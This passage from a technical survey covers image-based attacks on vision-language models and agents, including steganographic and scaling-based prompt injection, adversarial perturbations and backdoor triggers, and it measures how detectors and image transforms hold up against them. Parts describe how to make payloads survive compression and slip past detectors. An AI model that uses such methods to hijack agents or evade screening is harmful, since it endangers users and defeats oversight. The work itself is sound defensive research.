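| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Each rate comes from 1,000 image pairs. Against six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA and the same two earlier attacks each averaged about 10 points higher on a subset of 100 pairs than on the full set. Small tests of these attacks can therefore be misleading, even when they cover several models.

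An older attack's success rate can fall on one company's newer models and rise on another's. Jia and colleagues also reran the original M-Attack with their five surrogates. It succeeded 28.5% of the time on GPT-5.5, less than half its earlier rate on GPT-4o at a similar threshold. On Claude Opus 4.8 it succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% on Claude 3.5 in the earlier test. Both the surrogates and the target had changed, so the increase does not prove that Claude became more vulnerable, but a low rate on an older Claude model clearly does not guarantee a low rate on a newer one.

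Resistance to planted instructions looks much stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Neither test was limited to images.

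An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who can repeatedly place new images in front of an agent may therefore succeed even if each image usually fails.

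OpenAI's results show a similar difference between settings. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. An image on a web page is external content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Likewise, an injection test in which no attack succeeds does not establish that the model will resist injection in other settings.

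In tests on document images by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted every fixed attack, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often did not. There appear to be no comparable published figures for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. High success rates for visible commands on GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence of how the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models would respond, but it would be premature to assume that every current flagship resists such commands.

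Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not stop it from misreading a picture. Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate in Gray Swan's test, but IAU-FOA made it describe the wrong picture 75.6% of the time. An attacker who wants a shopping agent to mistake one product for another may not need the agent to obey any instruction.

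## Whether software detects the manipulation

An attack that would fool both the user and the model can still fail if a program scans the image first. The five methods leave different traces, so a detector built for one may be useless against another:

| Method | Trace | What a detector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Image scaling | Different content at different sizes | Whether large and small copies agree |
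| Steganography | Unusual pixel statistics | Whether the statistics fit an ordinary photo |
| Backdoors | A model that reacts abnormally to one pattern | The model itself, or its response to each image |
| Readable text | Legible words | Whether the words are an instruction to the model |
| Perturbations | Fine noise that steers the model | The noise, or answers that change after slight edits |

### False alarms when attacks are rare

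Suppose that one uploaded image in 100,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. A service with a million uploads a day receives 10 malicious images. The detector flags 9 of them along with about 10,000 clean ones, so only one alarm in about 1,100 is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

tp / [tp + f(1 − p)],

where p is the share of uploads that are malicious, t is the share of attacks caught and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching every attack would hardly help, because there would still be 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

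Combining detectors can reduce false alarms, but often means missing many more attacks. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image detectors on 2,022 attack images and 948 clean ones, all from tests of web agents. When one detector's alarm was enough to flag an image, the combination caught 50% of the attacks but also flagged 13.8% of the clean images. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree removed every false alarm but caught only 1.2% of the attacks.

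Data from a working product show the same problem. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.15 million web pages that a browser agent had read and a classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged as suspicious. They removed duplicates and had three AI models vote twice on each remaining page. Only 5.3% of the pages got the four out of six votes needed to confirm an injection.

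### ScaleGuard's comparison of sizes

Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard to catch SISS images, whose hidden text becomes readable when they shrink. It works in four steps:

1. The program prepares one view of the image at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, at 256, 128 and 64 pixels, using three resampling methods for each size.
2. A vision-language model reports the text in all ten views.
3. The program looks for text that appears in the small views but not in the large one.
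4. If enough of the small views agree, it rejects the image.

The researchers used 30 attack images and 30 clean ones to choose ScaleGuard's thresholds for similarity and agreement, then fixed the thresholds and tested it on 70 of each. ScaleGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). It rejected 28 attack images, 26 of which would have worked, and none of the clean ones.

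Zero false alarms in 70 clean images is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to roughly 4%, or some 40,000 false alarms per million clean uploads. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)⁷⁰, which drops to 5% when f is about 4.2%. Ruling out a rate above 1% by the same standard would take 299 clean images without a false alarm.

Ordinary text should rarely cause a false alarm in ScaleGuard, because text gets harder to read as an image shrinks. A photo of a stadium crowd holding up colored cards that spell a word might cause one, since the word is clearer in a small copy. The clean images in the test were chosen to match the attack images, so the test provides little evidence of how often such photos turn up in normal use.

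Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has access to the finished detector. They trained the generator for one round on eight images that ScaleGuard had missed. On 40 new attack images, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without the detector and 15.0% with it. ScaleGuard again rejected no clean images, this time out of 40, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

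The detector rejected 27.5% of the adapted images, down from 40% before adaptation. But fewer of the adapted images worked in the first place, and ScaleGuard stopped a similar share of those that did (11 of 17, compared with 26 of 43). One round of retraining therefore did not clearly help the attacker, although a more persistent attacker might do better.

ScaleGuard has to examine ten views of every upload, and the researchers do not report how long this takes. None of the nine small views is made with nearest-neighbor resampling, the method most exposed to the older pixel-by-pixel attack, so a picture hidden for that method might not appear in any of them. A service could fix this by adding a copy made with its own resizing software.

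### Statistical traces of hidden data

Steganalysis is the search for statistical signs of hidden data. For example, a photo might contain 1,000 color values of 120 and 800 of 121. If a program replaces the last binary digit of every value with a random bit, each of the two will occur about 900 times. A chi-square test checks whether the counts of such neighboring values are suspiciously close. The test works best when the hidden message is long. Hiding a 100-character command in a photo of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels changes about one color value in 8,000, which barely affects the counts.

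Pathade reports that three statistical tests detected 34.7% to 41.2% of images with hidden prompts. Trained neural detectors scored 48.1% on bit-level hiding, 52.7% on frequency hiding and 58.3% on learned hiding. Pathade concludes from these figures that the attack can partly evade detection, but gives no false-alarm rates. A program that flagged 40% of all images at random would also detect about 40% of the altered ones. The paper calls the neural results "detection accuracy". If half the test images were clean, guessing would score about 50%, so the detectors' results would be close to chance.

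The paper also gives conflicting results for the chi-square test. In one passage, 94.7% of the altered images show no significant deviation at the 5% level, so the test would flag only 5.3% of them, about the share expected for clean images. A later passage says the test flags 34.7%, which may reflect a looser threshold that would also produce more false alarms.

Pathade gives false-alarm rates for a separate set of four proposed defenses, including 3.2% for statistical detection and 7.8% for neural detection. These rates cannot be paired with the earlier detection figures. If the four defenses made mistakes independently, about 17% of legitimate images would wrongly trigger at least one of them.

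*Stego Battlefield* (May 2026) is a much more thorough test. Sun and colleagues ran eight detectors against its 12 hiding methods, seven of which hide pictures and five text. The hidden material included hateful memes and 520 harmful instructions. Seven of the detectors were neural networks, and the other used hand-designed statistics. The main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

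where TP is the number of altered images caught, FP the number of clean images flagged and FN the number of altered images missed. Half the test images were clean, so flagging everything would score 0.67.

When the training and test images came from the same photo collection and used the same hiding method, the two best detectors averaged over 0.99 on hidden pictures and about 0.97 on hidden text in the larger collection. They were almost perfect even on DeepMIH, whose altered images had a PSNR of 44 decibels. The hand-designed detector averaged 0.58 on hidden text, lower than the score for flagging every image.

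The neural detectors often failed when the test conditions changed:

| Detector and training method | F1 in matched test | Change | F1 after change |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| StegNet, trained on DS | 0.99 | Different photo collection | 0.03 |
| StegNet, trained on StegFormer | 0.98 | Images altered by DS | 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet, trained on HiDDeN | 0.98 | Images altered by CLPSTNet | 0.03 |

With equal numbers of clean and altered images, an F1 of 0.03 means that the detector caught at most 3% of the altered ones. Transfer was not always this bad, but a defender who does not know the attacker's hiding method cannot rely on the matched scores. Even the matched scores would be too low for screening uploads, because a detector with an F1 of 0.97 wrongly flags 3% of clean images if it makes both kinds of error equally often.

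Detectors could perhaps generalize better, since Liu and colleagues found that the HiNet decoder partly revealed pictures hidden by other models. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 50 pairs of original and altered images were enough to train an effective detector for a known model. Speed is not an obstacle, since most detectors in *Stego Battlefield* needed about 1.5 milliseconds per image.

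### Finding instructions in legitimate text

A text filter has to distinguish attacks from ordinary instructions on a web page, such as "click here" and "reply to this email".

One approach extracts the words with text-recognition software and passes them to a classifier. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this with five existing text classifiers on the *WAInjectBench* images. The best caught 29% of the attacks without a false alarm, and the others caught at most 7%. Extracting the text took an average of 79 seconds per screenshot.

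A model that examines the whole image can do better. In *WAInjectBench*, GPT-4o caught 75% to 94% of each of four kinds of attack with visible text, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 948 clean images. It caught 75% of the malicious pop-ups, while the best text classifier caught about 1% from their words. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra wording in the pop-ups obscured the instruction, but the change to the page's appearance was obvious.

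The *BrowseSafe++* test is harder because every attack page has a clean twin, with the same buttons, help text and layout but no injection. A detector cannot succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of page. Most of the injections came from real websites. These are the results for screenshots, with the share of attacks caught calculated from the reported accuracy:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
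|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, had an advantage because Chen and colleagues trained it on other pairs from the same benchmark. They did not test the strongest commercial models on screenshots. When given the pages as text, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% to 5%.

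False alarms also add up when a filter checks each part of a page separately. In *WAInjectBench*, a combination of text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of individual comments. With an average of 6.7 comments per page, it would flag 15.5% of clean pages if the errors were independent.

An attacker can also make an instruction less obvious. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one set of malicious posts to remove explicit commands but keep the intent, the detection rate of their best text classifier fell from 70% to 36%. They did not report whether the rewritten posts still worked on an agent.

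A model that can recognize an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that 74% of the injections a model followed were ones it had flagged in a separate detection test. A service may therefore need to run detection as a separate step that can block the page before the agent acts.

### Detecting perturbations

The detectors in *WAInjectBench* largely failed against WebInject, which adds a pixel perturbation to a web page. GPT-4o caught none of the 500 altered screenshots. JailGuard makes several modified copies of an image, asks a model to describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. It flagged 5.4% of the WebInject screenshots, barely more than the 5.0% of clean screenshots it flagged by mistake.

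In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) report that detection improved substantially when they prompted a model to examine the image for unnatural noise, read the text separately, and then check whether the two are consistent. With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 499 of 500 WebInject screenshots and flagged none of 500 clean images. With a general prompt about malicious images, it caught 66.2% of the screenshots. Switching from the general prompt to the more specific one raised Qwen3-VL-32B's detection rate from 10.2% to 67.0%.

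The zero false alarms are unconvincing because Li and Li drew the clean images from a set of 1,072 that included 1,000 photographs of yoga poses, while the attack images were all web screenshots. A detector that flagged every screenshot would have done almost as well. The prompt also describes greenish and purplish tints and states that real websites tend to use flat, clean colors. The detector could therefore flag a legitimate page with a grainy photo or heavy compression, and might miss a perturbation that looks different.

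The same weakness affects the paper's test of a simple text filter, which searches for phrases such as "ignore previous". Li and Li report that the filter caught 88.31% of attacks without a false alarm, but yoga photos rarely contain text that could trigger one.

SnapGuard checks pixel statistics as well as text. It measures the changes in brightness between neighboring pixels and treats an image as suspicious if those changes vary unusually little. Du and colleagues report that the full system flagged 53% of WebInject screenshots and 14% of clean ones. It flagged only 13% of screenshots containing a perturbed product photo, slightly below the rate for clean ones.

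It is not obvious why adding noise would make a page smoother. The low scores may partly reflect the simple layout of the attacked pages, since a mostly blank page would also score low. Comparing each attacked page's score with that of its clean version would show whether SnapGuard detects the perturbation or just the type of page.

### Checking a model for backdoors

A defender can look for a backdoor in a model before anyone uploads an image. One approach is to search for a small pattern that pushes many unrelated pictures toward the same output. A clean model should not have such a pattern. The attacker can train the model to resist this search, as BadVision does.

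A defender can also check each image as the model processes it. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* proposes CleanSight, a detector that measures how the model divides its attention between the image and the user's words. A trigger tends to shift attention toward the image tokens that contain it. If the image's share is abnormally high, CleanSight removes the tokens receiving the most attention. This method requires access to the attention values, which the developer of an open model has but a customer of a closed service does not.

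False alarms are less of a problem when the defender checks models instead of images. A company that vets 200 downloaded models a year with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about two, and could investigate both. A detector that runs on every image has the same base-rate problem as the others.

### Measuring detectability on equal terms

No published test appears to compare detection of all five methods on the same clean images. The pairs in *BrowseSafe++* are a good template for such a test. Each attack image would have a clean version resized and compressed in the same way, and the clean set would also include menus, documents, screenshots and grainy photos. For backdoors, the clean counterpart would be a model trained without the poisoned samples.

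The researchers would set every image detector to the same false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and report how many working attacks each one caught. For a 0.1% rate, they would need at least 3,000 clean images, because zero alarms in a smaller set could not rule out a higher rate. They would also keep some versions of each attack out of the detectors' training data. They would then repeat the test with attackers who knew the detector and had a fixed number of attempts to evade it.

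## Whether the payload survives image transforms

A service can stop an attack without detecting it. Most services resize or compress uploads for ordinary reasons, and either step may destroy the payload. Studies usually run the same attack with and without a transform, which gives

survival = success rate after the transform / success rate before it.

Survival rates mean little without the original success rate, since drops from 90% to 45% and from 4% to 2% both count as 50% survival.

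### What each transform does to an image

Resizing recalculates every pixel, so it destroys payloads that depend on exact pixel values, such as hidden bits, and weakens fine perturbations. It also damages data hidden in frequency coefficients, because the decoder's 8 × 8 blocks no longer cover the same parts of the picture. Large letters and visible triggers just get smaller.

JPEG compression rounds the frequency coefficients of each block, most coarsely for fine detail. At quality 85, the widely used libjpeg software rounds brightness coefficients to multiples of a step size that ranges from 3 to 36. Randomly replacing the last bit of every pixel value in a photo typically shifts a coefficient by about 0.5, so rounding removes most of that change, as well as much of a faint perturbation. Bold letters stay legible because they change the coefficients by far more than one step.

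Blur averages each pixel with its neighbors. This damages hidden bits, fine perturbations and the isolated dots of the older scaling attack. Strong blur also makes letters unreadable.

Noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel value. This easily destroys hidden bits, but a perturbation works through the combined effect of many pixels, and random changes to those pixels mostly cancel out.

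Cropping deletes anything near the edge, which may include a caption or a trigger in a corner. It also shifts the rest of the picture relative to the patches the vision encoder reads. Rotation recalculates almost every pixel, so it damages payloads that depend on exact pixel values, much as resizing does. It also tilts any letters or visible trigger.

### Hidden bits after averaging

Suppose a program replaces the last binary digit of every color value with a random bit, and a service then averages each 4 × 4 block into one pixel. Each value changes by −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the variance is 1/2. The average of 16 such changes has a standard deviation of

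√(1/2) / √16 ≈ 0.18 levels.

Rounding to whole numbers leaves only about one value in seven different from what the clean photo would have given. Each difference reflects the sum of 16 changes, so a decoder cannot recover the separate digits.

A short command leaves even less behind. Hiding 100 characters in a large photo changes about 400 scattered values, most of them alone in their block. Each one shifts its block's average by 1/16 of a level, which alters the rounded result about one time in 16, so only about 25 of the changes leave any trace. Noise with a standard deviation of one level is just as destructive, because the last bit is then correct 50.5% of the time, almost the same as chance.

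Pathade nevertheless reports that most of the attack's effect survives:

| Processing | Reported survival |
|---|---:|
| Brightness change of 10% | 74.9% |
| "25% scaling" | 71.8% |
| JPEG at quality 85 | 67.3% |
| Rotation by 3° | 63.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 1.0 | 58.2% |
| Simulated Google Drive processing | 62.8% |
| Simulated Twitter processing | 51.2% |
| Simulated Facebook processing | 43.7% |
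| Simulated Instagram processing | 38.9% |

The paper does not explain "25% scaling", and its test plan lists only sizes from 50% to 150% of the original. The table also does not separate the three hiding methods, which should behave very differently.

Frequency hiding could plausibly survive JPEG compression. In the earlier example, the program moved a coefficient of 47 to 40 for one bit value and to 50 for the other. If JPEG then rounds to multiples of 6, these become 42 and 48, and the decoder can still distinguish them. If JPEG rounds to multiples of 25, both become 50 and the bit is lost. Learned hiding could survive more kinds of processing if its training included them.

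The survival of bit-level hiding is much harder to explain. Pathade reports that its success rate fell from 18.9% to 11.2% after three rounds of compression, noise and scaling, a survival rate of 59%, which is slightly better than the table's figure for noise alone. The third binary digit, which the enhanced version sometimes uses, tolerates mild noise, but averaging would still mix neighboring values. If the measurements are right, they again suggest a general disturbance of the image rather than a readable message.

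### Letters under blur and rotation

Readable text has no exact pixel values to protect. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan and colleagues transformed their images of harmful requests, printed in 20-pixel black letters on white, and measured how often each model complied:

| Transform | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
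| Noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The same untransformed 20-pixel setting gave 48.2% on Qwen3-VL in the font-size test and 43.4% here.

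Heavy blur had a standard deviation of 5 pixels, which spreads each point over roughly 12 pixels, about the width of a letter at this size. Moderate blur, at 2 pixels, left most strokes distinct. Legibility depends on the amount of blur relative to the size of the letters, so an attacker can compensate by writing larger. Letters of 50 pixels under heavy blur would look like enlarged 20-pixel letters under moderate blur. Moderate blur reduced the attack's success on Mistral by only one point.

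The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but its figures support this only for GPT-4o. Claude's compliance rate fell by about half, as did the rates for Mistral and Qwen3-VL, which lost more percentage points because they started higher. GPT-4o complied with only 60 of the 1,000 requests before rotation, so its stability is of little use to an attacker.

Black text on white is also the easiest kind to preserve. Letters that differ from their background by only 5 levels, like the faint text in earlier experiments, have far less contrast, so mild noise or compression could erase them. An attacker who makes the text fainter to hide it therefore loses some robustness.

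### One transform that reveals and others that destroy

A scaling attack works only if the service shrinks the image, but a different transform applied first can break it. The older attack on nearest-neighbor resampling changes only the pixels that the resizer will read. If the service shifts the picture sideways by one pixel before resizing, as cropping can do, the resizer reads the untouched neighbors and produces the harmless photo.

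Filters can also weaken or remove the payload. If the attacker changed a pixel by 100, averaging it with its eight unaltered neighbors leaves a change of about 11. A median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of the nine, removes an isolated altered pixel in most smooth areas.

SISS images hold up much better, because their letters consist of broad areas of light and dark. Zhao and colleagues applied five generic defenses to 100 images before testing them on a small open model:

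| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| None | 68% |
| Area resampling | 67% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 67% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then area resampling | 69% |
| Gaussian low-pass filter (light blur) | 67% |
| Random masking, majority of five versions | 68% |

The combination with JPEG stopped three of the 68 working attacks and made four others succeed. The filters affect details a few pixels wide, which the reduction to 64 × 64 averages away anyway. A filter strong enough to remove the letters would also remove most of the scene. Milder resizing and ScaleGuard both worked much better against SISS.

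### Perturbations before and after training for transforms

An optimized perturbation can be highly effective and very fragile at the same time. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) measured one such attack on the open model Qwen-VL:

| Transform | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| None | 92% |
| Mild noise (σ = 0.02) | 91% |
| Stronger noise (σ = 0.05) | 19% |
| Resizing to 90% and back | 10% |
| Light blur | 9% |
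| Cropping to 90% | 7% |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 6% |

On the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, the mild noise has a standard deviation equivalent to about 5 levels out of 255. Adding it made almost no difference, but resizing the image by a tenth, which a viewer would barely notice, removed nearly all of the payload's effect. Resizing and compression systematically suppress fine detail, and cropping moves the pattern relative to the encoder's patches. An attacker who ignores preprocessing may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the model's defenses.

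The attacker can prepare for this by optimizing the image over several transformed copies at once:

minimize (1/K) Σₖ L(τₖ(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where τ₁ to τ_K are the transforms and L measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's goal. A change that helps only on the untouched image now lowers just one term of the sum. The optimization favors patterns that help on all the copies, and these tend to be coarser. CrossMPI, the attack that makes a model misread the user's question, uses six versions. Yang and colleagues optimize each image as it is and after scaling, rotation, a brightness change, blur and noise.

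JPEG poses an extra problem because its rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot tell which way to change a pixel. Attackers can solve this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) adds a term to its attack that penalizes any loss of effect after differentiable versions of JPEG and similar processing.

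*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) directly measures how much this helps. Its attack, PRAC, alters a product photo within a budget of 8 so that a shopping agent chooses that product from five. On average, agents chose the target 83.7% of the time with the altered photo and 20.7% with the original. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's rate to 22.6%, or to 41.3% when the attacker included JPEG in the optimization. If the tests are comparable, compression removed about 97% of the original effect, and optimizing for JPEG restored about a third of it.

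Perturbations designed to transfer can also survive image transforms without being tuned to the target. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), such attacks succeeded 29.39% of the time on average after JPEG compression, with rates from 8.4% to 74.4% on individual models. After diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator adds noise and then reconstructs a clean picture, they still succeeded 54.0% of the time on the open model OpenFlamingo. A perturbation that works on several encoders cannot depend on the quirks of one, which may also make it less sensitive to small changes in the image.

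Larger changes survive best. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used an image generator to alter what a robot's camera sees, without the limit on pixel changes that keeps ordinary perturbations faint. Even after JPEG compression at quality 10, which leaves obvious blocks in a picture, the attack success rate was 90% on one robot model and 100% on another, compared with 23% and 14% for clean images.

### Backdoor triggers

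A backdoor's robustness depends on both the trigger and what the model saw in training. In *Poison Ink* (2021), Zhang and colleagues compared triggers on an image classifier with 100 categories:

| Trigger | Untransformed | Shrunk and padded | Rotated by 15° | Cropped and resized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible patch | 100.0% | 31.5% | 6.1% | 55.3% |
| Last binary digits | 97.3% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
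| *Poison Ink* | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The last-digit trigger's success rate fell to about 1%, the rate for random guessing among 100 categories. After a horizontal flip it was 97.2%, because flipping moves the pixel values without changing them. *Poison Ink* colors the edges of objects, which remain after rotation or shrinking. The network that hides its trigger also trained on randomly transformed images. Without that training, the attack's success rate after resizing was 43.7% instead of almost 100% on the small images of CIFAR-10.

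These results partly depend on training that favored the attack. The researchers trained every classifier on transformed images, including transformed triggers. When they trained without these transforms on CIFAR-10, *Poison Ink*'s success rate after shrinking and padding fell from 83.1% to 39.8%.

For vision-language models, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, put the trigger in an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes the whole picture as waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attacker blends some amplitudes with those of a second picture:

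new amplitude = (1 − α) × original + α × second picture.

The phases stay the same, so objects keep their shapes and places. The attacker then trains only the model's connecting layer, with 40% of the samples poisoned. On the Flickr8k photo collection, the backdoor responded as follows:

| Model | Untransformed | After JPEG | After blur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
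| LLaVA | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

Blur nearly disabled the backdoor in LLaVA but left three quarters of its effect in InstructBLIP, so a defender cannot judge a filter by testing it on one model. On the COCO photos, LLaVA kept 95% of its original success rate after JPEG compression, the largest share retained in the study. But its original rate was only 54.5%, and BLIP-2 had a higher success rate after compression, at 55.9%.

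*BadVLA* (2025) also reports that a backdoor in a robot model still worked under JPEG compression at quality 20 and under substantial noise. Compression weakens some triggers, but it does not make a poisoned model safe to use.

### Transforms as a deliberate defense

A service usually resizes and compresses images in predictable ways, so an attacker can test the payload against these transforms or include them in the optimization. Transforms added as a defense can be stronger and vary from image to image, but they also degrade images from innocent users.

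JPEG compression helps against attacks that were not built to survive it. In *PDA* (2026), it raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.25 to 0.51 in an image-recognition test and from 0.45 to 0.68 in a question-answering test, but many answers were still wrong.

*MissClick* (2026) tested JPEG compression and blur against perturbations that make a computer-use model click on the attacker's chosen part of the screen. Without these defenses, the attack worked in 45% of cases on OS-Atlas and 63% on UGround. JPEG at quality 75 or blur cut the success rate below 5%, though the attacker had not adapted to either defense. JPEG also lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%.

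Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose again that one image in 100,000 is malicious. Across a million screenshots, compression would stop about 4 of the 10 attacks on OS-Atlas but cause roughly 49,500 extra wrong clicks. A successful attack, such as a hijacked payment, can do far more harm than a wrong click, but it would have to do over 10,000 times as much for compression to be worthwhile. Compressing only images from untrusted sources would stop more attacks per extra wrong click.

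The loss of normal performance also varies by task. After JPEG compression at quality 20, the robots in *BadVLA* still completed more than 90% of their tasks when the trigger was absent, perhaps because picking up an object requires less fine detail than finding a small button. For the classifier in *Poison Ink*, adding noise as a defense lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 24 percentage points but lowered the trigger's success rate by only 10.

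Generic transforms are a poor defense against readable text at any strength. A blur that makes a malicious sentence illegible also makes an invoice or a menu illegible if its letters are the same size. An attacker can use larger letters that survive the blur, which ordinary users have no reason to do.
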